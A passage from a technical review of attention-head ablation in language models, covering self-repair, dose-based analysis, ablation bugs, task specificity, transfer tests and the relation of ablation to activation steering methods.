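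Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer refines a draft of the prediction held in the stream. On this account, when several heads can move names, the earliest one with a name to move does so, which leaves nothing for later heads to move. If that head is removed, a later one moves the name instead. In support, they note that backup heads move names on some ordinary texts, and start doing so on the task sentences when given the name movers' usual input. But they observed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, so this explanation can't cover every head.

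### Is it repair at all?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is opposition that was already present before the ablation. An ablation only compares the model with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on when something fails from another component that always pushes back in proportion to what it receives. Ahmad et al. varied the strength of the intervention to tell the two apart.

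In one study, researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and their contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). If an experimenter sets the neuron to some value v, the dose is

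λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Then m = 2.5 and Δ = −3.

| Value given to the neuron | v | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 4 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 2.5 | 0 |
| Its value on the false partner | 1 | −1 |
| Average over a dataset, say 2 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.67 |

A dose of 0 removes the information about whether the statement is true. Zero ablation goes well past that point here and pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement does. The overshoot also varies between pairs. If the two activations were 4 and 3, zero ablation would give a dose of −7. Standard ablations therefore give each prompt a different dose, which the experimenter doesn't choose. This might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test it on ordinary text.

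They then measured how other components responded. These were mostly single neurons, along with single components of what heads write. With the core held at a given dose, they gave one such component the activation it has on the partner statement, where they had set the core to the mirror-image dose. The resulting loss in the model's preference for the right verdict is the component's contribution, E. Within the range from λ = −1 to λ = +1, E was close to a straight line:

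E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, and one with positive γ is a relay. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line is −0.195 − 0.653λ. This neuron lowers the preference for the right verdict by about 0.85 in the intact model and by about 0.20 with the core at its midpoint, but raises it by about 0.46 with the core reversed. On the dose account, the neuron opposes the core throughout, which helps once the core is wrong. The intact and reversed values alone might suggest instead that the neuron had begun to compensate for the error.

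Of the 81 components that could respond to the core, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three doses and tested them at two new ones, λ = ½ and λ = −½, where the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper for components whose input weights align with what the core writes (rank correlation 0.73), so part of the response can be predicted from the weights before any ablation.

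### How far the dose account goes

The straight lines are evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly at some threshold. They are weaker evidence for a strictly linear law, because many smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. The response levels off beyond λ = −1, and zero ablation often falls in that range.

They also studied a single task, read the answer from one token, and chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for components chosen differently. They also tested the account on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the line, all as counterweights, and the other three didn't.

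"Opposition" also describes some counterweights better than others. For one component of a head in Mistral-7B, the fitted line is 0.302 − 0.083λ, so it supports the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by about 0.39 with the core reversed. It counteracts the core's signal but supports the right answer in both cases, so it could fairly be called a backup. McDougall's backup heads look similar, since they attend less to a name that the name movers have promoted. A head can therefore be both a backup and a standing response to the usual head.

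Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues reversed signals, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deleting them usually does. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't apply to deletion.

### Reading a small effect

Suppose again that a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The meaning of this drop depends on what made up for the other 0.3.

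| Source of the 0.3 | What the 0.2 measures | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Later components stopped subtracting it | The head's net contribution in the intact model | See whether they push against the token before the removal |
| Backup heads began adding it | The model's loss, which understates what the head normally does | See whether they contribute more after the removal |
| The final divisor shrank | The head's effect mixed with a side effect of the ablation | Repeat the ablation with the divisor fixed |

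Several sources of recovery can act at once. The dose account suggests another check, which is to repeat the removal at several strengths and see whether the response grows steadily or appears suddenly. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation because it changes the length of the residual stream vector the most.

These results are fairly reassuring for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an effect that has shrunk by half will often still stand out. The risk of missing a component is greatest near the cutoff and on narrow tasks where the repair is almost complete. For example, removing all three name movers together reduced the logit difference by 5%, but path patching had already identified them as the heads with the largest direct effect.

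## What does a drop in performance prove about a head's function?

A head can be important even if removing it lowers performance only slightly. A large drop is stronger evidence that the head matters, but researchers often conclude more from it than it supports. For example, if removing a head lowers a model's score on sums, someone might call that head an addition head. The name can imply any of five claims, and each needs its own experiment.

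| Claim | Experiment that supports it |
|---|---|
| The head matters for this task | Remove it and measure the drop |
| It matters more than comparable heads | Remove many random sets of heads from the same layers and compare the drops on new examples |
| It matters for this task only | Remove it while the model does other tasks |
| It holds certain information | Try to read the information from its output, and from the outputs of other heads |
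| It carries out a certain computation | Move its output into a prompt that asks for a different computation, and see whether the answer follows |

### Removing the right head

None of these experiments works if the code removes something other than the head. As the first section explained, a head has to be zeroed before the output projection, because that matrix mixes the heads together. Take a layer with two heads, each with a single averaged value of 1, and a residual stream of two numbers. The rows of the output matrix are (1, 4) for head 1 and (3, 2) for head 2:

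[1, 1] W_O = 1 · (1, 4) + 1 · (3, 2) = (4, 6)

Suppose the score is the first coordinate of the result.

| Intervention | Layer output | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 6) | 4 | 0 |
| Remove head 1 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Remove head 2 | (1, 4) | 1 | 3 |
| Zero the first output coordinate | (0, 6) | 0 | 4 |
| Zero the second output coordinate | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |

Head 2 matters three times as much as head 1. Faulty code zeroes the first coordinate instead of removing head 1, and the second coordinate instead of removing head 2. Head 1 therefore appears to do everything and head 2 nothing, although three quarters of what the code removed from the first coordinate came from head 2.

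In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang found this fault in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two methods' top five heads had none in common. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. The two methods differed by 0.067 nats per head on average, more than twice the effect of removing a typical head. Huang's corrected code includes an automatic test to check that it zeroes the chosen head's values before the projection and leaves all others unchanged.

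### Scores that can't move

Huang's main task was copying. The model read four common words, then the first three again, and had to produce the fourth. GPT-2 small did this with 99.5% accuracy. On a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, its accuracy was 0.0%.

Arithmetic accuracy was already zero before ablation, so no ablation could lower it. Because of this floor effect, accuracy alone can't show whether the copying heads play a part in arithmetic.

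Accuracy near its ceiling can still fall, but only when a wrong token becomes more probable than the right one. In the copying task, the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, a probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.412 nats on average, to a probability of about 0.29. If the most probable wrong token has a probability of 0.1, the model still gives the right answer, so accuracy doesn't change. Log-probability reflects the effect of removing a head in both tasks, so Huang used it to rank the heads.

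### Comparable heads

A ranking of heads always has a top five, even if no head matters much. Measuring the effect of heads on the same examples used to choose them also exaggerates the effect, as happened when Michel and colleagues picked the best head in each layer. Huang therefore ranked the heads on 100 copying examples and tested the top five on another 100.

Two controls show what other heads would have done. One draws five heads at random from the whole model, 1,000 times. The other also makes 1,000 draws, but replaces each chosen head with a different head from the same layer. The effect of the top five, 0.412 nats, is the average of five single removals. The same average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. The p-value is

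p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of draws and k is how many of them match or exceed the chosen heads. No draw did, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for both controls.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares its selected heads with random heads outside the selected sets, but draws only five random sets of each size. With five draws, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6 by the formula above. Five draws give a rough average for random heads, but they are too few to show how unusual the selected heads are.

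Matching by layer is useful because damage in an early layer can spread through the rest of the model. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, three of them in the first. No head in the first layer can be an induction head, since induction relies on a head in an earlier layer. So the model may need these three heads for copying even though they don't perform the induction step, and Huang doesn't claim they do.

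### One task or many

To test whether the five heads mattered specifically for copying, Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so removing these heads also worsened arithmetic performance by about 0.273 nats. For random heads the difference averaged 0.011, but it varied so much that p was 0.078. In a larger rerun, with 500 examples per task and a commitment to report the result whatever it was, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. The heads still affected copying much more than the controls did, but the rerun gave no strong evidence that their effect was specific to copying.

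The same test gave p = 0.001 in DistilGPT2, so specificity may differ between models. But arithmetic is a poor comparison task because neither model can do it. Removing a head may make the right number less probable just by disrupting the model's general predictions about what follows an equals sign. A task the intact model does well would be a better comparison.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used a stricter measure called selectivity, which is how much removing a head harms performance on one type of question minus the most it harms performance on any other type. Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates, clock times and, as a control, facts. In Mistral, removing one first-layer head lowered the log-probability of the right answer in arithmetic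 by 0.877 nats, but it harmed performance on another type of question almost as much, so the head's selectivity was only 0.001. A test on arithmetic alone would have made the head seem specialized for arithmetic.

Selectivity can also depend on the measure. One head in Qwen looked fairly specific to arithmetic by log-probability, with a drop of 0.258 nats and a selectivity of 0.170. But when Quirke checked the model's written answers, removing this head turned 9.2% of arithmetic answers from right to wrong, compared with 10.0% for the most affected other questions, which were mostly about clock times.

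### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked the same question about circuits. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each task, they estimated the effect of every attention head and feed-forward block in each of 1,000 examples. The task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% in at least half the examples. They then zeroed these components and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

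The circuits were consistent across examples. With the main method of estimating effects, a task's circuit typically contained 88.6% of the components selected for a single example. On most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and feed-forward blocks.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani compared each circuit with the circuits for the other five tasks:

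specificity gap = (drop on task A without A's circuit) − (average drop on task A without another task's circuit)

If removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points and removing the other circuits lowers it by 59 on average, the gap is 1 point. The comparison also includes circuits built from individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for the two methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP.

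| Units in the circuit | Method | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Removing circuits of heads and blocks hurt performance on other tasks almost as much as on the circuits' own tasks. Mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average instead of zero, gave much the same result, so zeroing doesn't explain the lack of specificity. Neuron circuits were far more specific but much less consistent: they typically contained only about 4% of the neurons selected for a single example.

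This is weaker evidence about attention heads than about feed-forward blocks. In the two Gemma models, feed-forward blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, and a model without most of them will do badly at almost anything. The components in a circuit also depended more on the method than on the task. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

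Bair and colleagues, by contrast, found sets of five heads whose removal hurt mathematics far more than general tasks. The two results are compatible because Bair's group first excluded heads whose removal damages many abilities, while Li and Subramani kept the components that mattered most for a task, whether or not other tasks needed them too.

### Heads with several functions

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits share 17 components, three of which are attention heads. One gives 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Another, head 18 of layer 15, gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in logic problems and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. Someone who studied only one of these tasks might call it a digit head or a name head, and removing it during that task wouldn't expose the mistake.

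*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the habit of choosing a task, finding the heads it needs and naming them after it. This produces a long list of labels that doesn't show how the heads are related. The labels can also be too narrow. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". To identify these heads, they passed single tokens through the model's first feed-forward block and then the head, and checked whether the next item in the series got the highest logit. This is more direct evidence of what a head can compute than a drop in performance. But the head they studied most closely, in Pythia-1.4B, also completes acronyms, copies tokens and predicts numbers greater than an earlier one.

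Heads with several roles seem to be common. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers inspected the ten directions most closely tied to it and judged by eye whether these had a common theme, so the 90% figure is rough. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B by type of operation, leaving out attention to default tokens. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention.

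As Kadem and Zheng point out, removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them. A drop in performance therefore shows that the task depends on the head, but not which of those functions it depends on.

Heads with the same label may also behave differently. Kissane and colleagues found that some induction heads in GPT-2 small mainly respond when a long sequence of tokens repeats, while others respond to short repeats. A test with only short repeats could make a long-repeat head look useless.

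### Reading information from a head

To test whether a head's output contains certain information, researchers train a simple classifier on it. Quirke averaged the outputs for each type of question and assigned each new prompt to the type with the nearest average. Using the five most selective heads for a question type together, the classifier identified the type with 76% to 93% accuracy. Using one head in Llama 3 8B, it identified which property of a number the question asked about, such as being odd or prime, with 92% accuracy.

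But a classifier could identify the type of question at least as well from randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Many heads read from the same residual stream, so it isn't surprising that information about the prompt turns up in many of them. A successful classifier is therefore weak evidence of a head's particular role unless the comparison heads do worse.

It also doesn't show that the model uses the information in the form the classifier reads. Quirke gave Qwen problems of the form (a ± b) × c and found a direction in the residual stream that clearly distinguished plus from minus. Quirke then added this direction to the stream to try to make the model add instead of subtract, or the reverse. In 32 attempts each way, the model never gave the other operation's answer. With 32 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 10.9%, and for one of the two switches, the intervention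 barely affected the output.

### Moving a computation to another prompt

If a head's output causes the rest of the model to add, moving that output into a subtraction prompt should push the answer towards the sum. Questions about clock times looked like a good test case in Qwen, because removing the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with 0.486 nats for the next most affected type of question.

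Quirke then examined the leading head, head 0 of the first layer. After removing it everywhere, he put its original output back at some positions and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = (damage repaired) / (damage from removing the head)

Restoring the head's output while the model processed the question repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% for restoring it at the answer. The head therefore matters mainly during the question, which is where the model would have to detect an instruction to add.

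The transfer test used pairs of prompts such as "What time is it 2 hours after 3:00?" and "What time is it 2 hours before 3:00?" Quirke took the head's output from the addition prompt and put it into the subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of 5:00, the answer to the addition prompt, by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as probable. By itself, this looks like a successful transfer of addition.

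In the control, the source and target prompts used the same operation but differed in other ways. The log-probability of the source's answer rose even more, by 1.338 nats, although there was no change of operation to transfer. Answers that made no sense for either prompt also became more probable. The head's output evidently carried general information about the source prompt, with no sign that it carried anything specific to addition.

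This head may have been an unlikely place to find such an instruction, because a first-layer head reads only token embeddings. But heads in later layers failed the test too. The table shows five heads that the model needs mainly while reading the question.

| Model and question type | Layer and head | Recovery from the prompt | Change in log-probability of source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0, 0 | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
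| Llama, digit properties | 0, 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8, 11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6, 4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Removing a head can lower a model's performance on a task, a classifier can identify the task from the head's output, and restoring that output can recover the lost performance. Even when all three are true, inserting the output into another prompt may not make the model perform the same computation there.

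### How far the negative result goes

The full transfer test, with matched controls, covers about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five types of computation. Each type has only 25 prompts, and Quirke does not give a complete set of confidence intervals for these transfers.

A negative result is also weak evidence unless the method can detect a transferable state when one exists. Quirke ran two positive controls, both on the residual stream rather than on single heads. In the first, the prompt left the task unclear, and adding a vector known to encode the task raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector never changed the answer. The transfer tests on heads resembled this harder case, since every target prompt stated what to compute.

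The second control did involve overriding an instruction. Quirke trained a small transformer three times to add and subtract the digits 0 to 9, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one version, a compact state in the residual stream determined whether the model added or subtracted, and changing that state redirected the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two versions formed no strong state of this kind, so they provided no test of the method. These controls show that such transfers can work in the residual stream, but not that the method would detect an instruction carried by a single attention head in a large model.

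A head could fail this test and still take part in the computation. Several heads might carry the instruction to subtract, so replacing one would leave the others in place. A head might also do part of the addition and pass on a partial result instead of an instruction to add. The test is good evidence against a single head acting as a portable switch between operations, but it doesn't rule out these other roles.

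### What a sound ablation study reports

- The exact point at which the code changes the head's output, with a test that the other heads in the layer are unaffected.
- The replacement value, and whether a second kind of replacement gives the same result.
- The intact model's score on every task, and a graded measure such as log-probability alongside accuracy.
- The effect on examples that played no part in choosing the heads.
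- The full range of effects from many random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers.
- The effect on other tasks that the intact model can do.
- Whether later components changed their output after the removal, since self-repair can hide part of the effect.
- For claims about information or computation, the result of a reading or transfer test, with its matched controls and a positive control of the same kind.

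## In what sense is removing a head activation engineering?

Turner and colleagues write that removing heads "can also be seen as activation engineering". Their paper contains two definitions of the term, and whether removing heads qualifies depends on which one we use.

### Two definitions

In the paper's abstract, activation engineering means changing activations at inference time to control a model's output. In its review of earlier work, the term means creating vectors that cause desired changes in the text when added to the activations of a model with fixed weights.

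Removing a head fits the broad definition in the abstract, since setting the head's output to zero changes an activation. It can also fit the additive definition, even though the researcher creates no vector, because removing an output z has the same effect as adding −z. The vector −z differs from text to text, but that doesn't disqualify it, since Turner and colleagues count a method that computes a new change for every query among their predecessors.

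The condition about purpose is harder to meet. One definition requires an aim to control the output, and the other requires "desired changes". Michel and colleagues masked heads to find out which ones BERT needed, not to produce particular translations or classifications. Their experiment performs the same operation as activation engineering but without its aim, so strictly it meets neither definition.

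### Activation Addition

The method that Turner and colleagues propose, Activation Addition, computes a steering vector from two short prompts:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property to be controlled, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer.
3. Subtract one recording from the other.
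4. Multiply the difference by a number c, which sets the strength.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the stream entering the same layer, and let the model continue.

If h₊ and h₋ are the recordings for "Love" and "Hate", the stream h becomes

h + c (h₊ − h₋)

The method needs no training, but the user has to choose the layer and the value of c. The addition applies only to the first few positions of the user's prompt, so attention heads in later layers must carry its effect to the positions where the model writes new text.

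Turner and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, which the model had to continue with the opposite sentiment. A separate classifier judged the continuations. LLaMA-3 8B continued negative reviews positively 41.7% of the time without steering and 66.9% of the time with it. Steering also made the text less fluent, raising its perplexity, as measured by another language model, from 6.09 to 15.2. A score for how closely the continuation matched the review fell from 0.426 to 0.275, so some of the positive continuations may have had little to do with the film. When the model had to turn positive reviews negative, steering raised the success rate from 13.8% to 26.8%.

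### One formula for removing and steering

Activation Addition works on the whole residual stream, but the same kind of addition can be made to one head's output. Suppose the head writes z on the current text and its mean output over many texts is m. Each intervention then adds something to z:

- Zero ablation adds −z.
- Mean ablation adds m − z.
- Steering adds a fixed vector v.

The following decomposition is this reference's own derivation, not a published result:

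−z = (m − z) + (−m)

Zero ablation is therefore mean ablation plus a constant shift. The term m − z cancels whatever in the head's output varies between texts. The term −m is the same on every text, so it has the form of a steering vector.

The toy model with two prompts confirms this. Head A writes (2, 1) on the first prompt and (1, 1) on the second, so m = (1.5, 1).

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
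|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation adds m − z | (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| The shift adds −m | (−1.5, −1) | (−1.5, −1) |
| Together they add −z | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Mean ablation changes the scores from 3 and 2 to 2.5 and 2.5, and the shift then lowers both to 1. If we add −m to the intact model instead, both scores fall by 1.5, to 1.5 and 0.5, so the first prompt still scores one point more than the second. Steering this head therefore preserves its information about the prompt, whereas either ablation erases it.

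The vectors add up exactly in any transformer, but their effects on the output usually don't, because later layers aren't linear. Even in the toy model, the shift raises the loss on the first prompt by 0.153 nats when applied to the intact model and by 0.234 nats when applied after mean ablation. We therefore can't calculate the effect of zero ablation by measuring the effects of mean ablation and the shift separately on the intact model and adding them.

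The shift can be the larger part of what zero ablation does. In Li and Janson's experiment on GPT-2 small, zero ablation typically did far more damage than mean ablation. A researcher who zeroes a head to see what it does with the text may therefore mostly be measuring the effect of a steering vector that nobody chose. (The dose formula in the section on self-repair describes a similar overshoot for single neurons.)

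The decomposition also explains how replacing a head's output with a mean can *add* information. To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt took a head's mean output ā over prompts that clearly showed a task and inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers. If m is the head's mean over the shuffled prompts, this intervention adds

ā − z = (m − z) + (ā − m)

The first term is again mean ablation. The second is the difference between the head's average outputs on two kinds of prompt, and such differences are a standard source of steering vectors. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) describes Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages activation differences over many positive and negative examples instead of using a single pair. The paper also counts inserting function vectors into unrelated prompts as evidence that steering works. So replacing a head's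 output with a mean can be ablation or steering, depending on which texts were used to compute the mean.

### Scaling a head and removing a direction

One operation between removing a head and adding a vector to its output is scaling, which multiplies the output by a number. Multiplying by 0 removes the head, a number between 0 and 1 weakens it, a number above 1 amplifies it, and a negative number reverses it. Michel and colleagues' mask is the special case in which the number is 0 or 1.

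Removing a direction takes out only the part of a vector that lies along one line. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, z becomes

z − (z · u) u

The dot product measures how far z extends along u, and the subtraction sets that amount to zero. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, call this vector rejection. They also describe a more general operation, affine steering, which multiplies activations by a matrix and then adds a vector:

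z′ = Az + b

All the interventions in this section fit that form. The table applies them to head A of the toy model.

| Intervention | A multiplies z by | b | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 0 | m | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Scaling by ½ | ½ | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Scaling by 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Removing the direction (1, 0) | 0 along (1, 0), 1 elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 |
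| Adding −m | 1 | −m | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Scaling changes the gap between the two scores, adding a vector preserves it, and ablation reduces it to zero. Removing the direction (1, 0) gives the same scores as zero ablation here, but it leaves the 1 that head A writes in the second coordinate. Head B still cancels that 1, so the stream's second coordinate ends up at a value that the intact model also produces.

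Researchers usually remove a direction from the whole residual stream at every layer. This removes one kind of information, whichever component wrote it, whereas removing a head removes everything that head writes.

### How well scaling works

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, compared scaling with adding vectors. They wrote the two interventions on an activation h as

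h (1 + βα)  and  h + βv

where training sets the number α or the vector v, and β sets the strength. When β is 0, nothing changes. When βα is −1, scaling removes the activation.

One of their tasks gave the model a false statement and then a question, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The other was indirect object identification. They trained each intervention to favour the right answer at β = 1 and the wrong one at β = −1, to keep the probabilities of other tokens unchanged, and to change as few numbers as possible. They intervened on the output of each feed-forward block and the combined output of each attention block, not on single heads.

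In GPT-2 small, scaling did about as well as adding vectors at switching the answer without disturbing other tokens, and it needed far fewer learned parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one intervention per layer and position, scaling requires 48 layers × 19 tokens = 912 parameters. Adding vectors requires 1,459,200, because each vector is 1,600 numbers long.

Scaling accounted for about 85% of the best trade-offs between switching the answer and changing few numbers. The measure favours scaling, though, because each vector added in GPT-2 small can count as up to 768 changes, while a scalar in the same place counts as one. The better argument for scaling is that it worked even though a multiplier can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model already writes, so these two tasks needed no new direction. Both tasks are a choice between two tokens, and the result may not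 carry over to changing the tone or topic of a long text.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar comparison on common-sense and mathematics questions in Gemma2-9B-it. Scaling selected feed-forward activations gave an average accuracy of 83.96%, and adding a fixed vector instead gave 82.05%. Choosing the activations at random lowered accuracy to 79.08%, so in this test the choice of activations mattered more than the choice between scaling and adding.

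### Removing sentiment

Sentiment is convenient for comparing removal with addition because researchers have done both with the same direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the residual stream with positive words towards one end and negative words towards the other. One of their several methods was to subtract the average activation on negative adjectives from the average on positive ones.

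Removing this direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. For example, a model that scored 90% where guessing would give 50% would drop to about 60%. Removing the direction only at commas, where the model had apparently gathered the sentiment of the preceding words, caused nearly half of the loss. Tigges and colleagues also added multiples of the direction while GPT-2 continued a glowing review. As they pushed further towards the negative end, the continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

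In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) found a sentiment direction without using sentences labelled positive or negative. He averaged a model's activations over about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine categories (eight emotions and a neutral one), then took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. He removed this direction at every layer and position and tested the models on 872 sentences, where guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

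| Model | Intact accuracy | Without the direction | Average change with a random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.96% | 82.45% | −0.15 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | −0.88 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | −0.08 points |

The drops are large, but the control is weak. Radwan drew only three random directions per model, too few to support his claim that one of the drops lies 196 standard deviations from the random average. Giving the random directions the same length as the sentiment direction also doesn't ensure that removing them changes the activations equally. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, and a direction chosen because activations differ along it probably holds more. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) corrects for this by scaling the removal of its emotion directions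 separately for each example to change the activations as much as a random removal does.

Radwan also tried to steer the models by adding the direction during text generation. This worked in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma models. Yet the removal had impaired Qwen3 8B most, reducing its performance to chance. Removal was tested on classifying sentences and addition on writing text, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a direction a model depends on can't always be used to steer it.

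### How researchers classify removal

Even papers from 2026 differ in how they use "activation engineering" and "steering". *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms and describes both as injecting a direction into a model's hidden states. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses "activation engineering" for any method that changes activations to control outputs, of which steering vectors are one family. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) lists activation scaling among steering methods, and removing a head is the same as scaling its output by zero.

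Surveys also differ in how they define steering. Ostermann and colleagues define it as additive intervention at inference time. They point out that researchers first used such interventions as experimental probes, and that activation patching uses similar ones "for analysis rather than adaptation". But in practice they don't limit the term to adding fixed vectors. Their examples of steering include a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues, whose method of removing a direction Radwan adopted.

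Wehner and colleagues prefer the name "representation engineering", which they also apply to methods that change weights. Their survey includes removing a direction but leaves out activation patching, because patching fully replaces an activation. It isn't clear whether this would exclude head removal, since zeroing a head fully replaces the head's own output but changes only one term in the residual stream.

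Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest answer in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. They list ablation both among methods for locating the components responsible for a behaviour and, together with scaling, among methods for steering. They call the two versions "operationally identical" and distinguish them by their objective. They put adding vectors in a separate category. This classification seems right, because people use ablation for both purposes.

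### Three uses of the same operation

In practice, researchers remove heads for three purposes, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Purpose | What happens to the head afterwards | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring importance | The researcher switches it back on | Performance drops more than it does without comparable heads |
| Choosing where to steer | The researcher scales it, adds a vector to it or retrains it | Steering works better there than at other heads |
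| Steering | It stays off while people use the model | The unwanted behaviour stops and other abilities survive |

Most experiments in the earlier sections measured how important heads are. A study that uses ablation to choose where to steer adds a second intervention, the steering itself. Stoehr and colleagues cite several studies that first identified single components, such as name mover heads, and then changed the model's answers by scaling only those components. Zhang and colleagues describe studies that locate the heads and other components that matter for arithmetic and then restrict further training to them. This training changes weights, so it isn't activation engineering, even though the studies may have used ablation to find the heads.

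Removing a head is itself steering when the head stays off. For example, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* prunes heads to stop a model from reciting its training text. Zhang and colleagues also mention suppressing components to keep a model from mixing up languages.

Success at one of these purposes doesn't guarantee success at another. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) observe that most methods are designed either to understand models or to control them, seldom both. They also point to a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features that predict a model's behaviour are not the ones that steer it. Their experiments concern features read from activations, not heads ranked by ablation, but heads could show a similar gap. For example, if the head whose removal lowered Llama 3.2 1B's biology score to chance only handles the question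 format, as Bair and colleagues suspect, amplifying it wouldn't add to the model's knowledge of biology.

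## Can removing heads be used to control what a model does?

In 2023, researchers ablated heads mainly to interpret models, as Turner and colleagues wrote that year. Several groups have since removed heads to make a model less biased, less likely to reproduce its training text or less likely to help with harmful requests. Removal has worked for some of these purposes, but usually with unwanted side effects that the researchers only partly measured.

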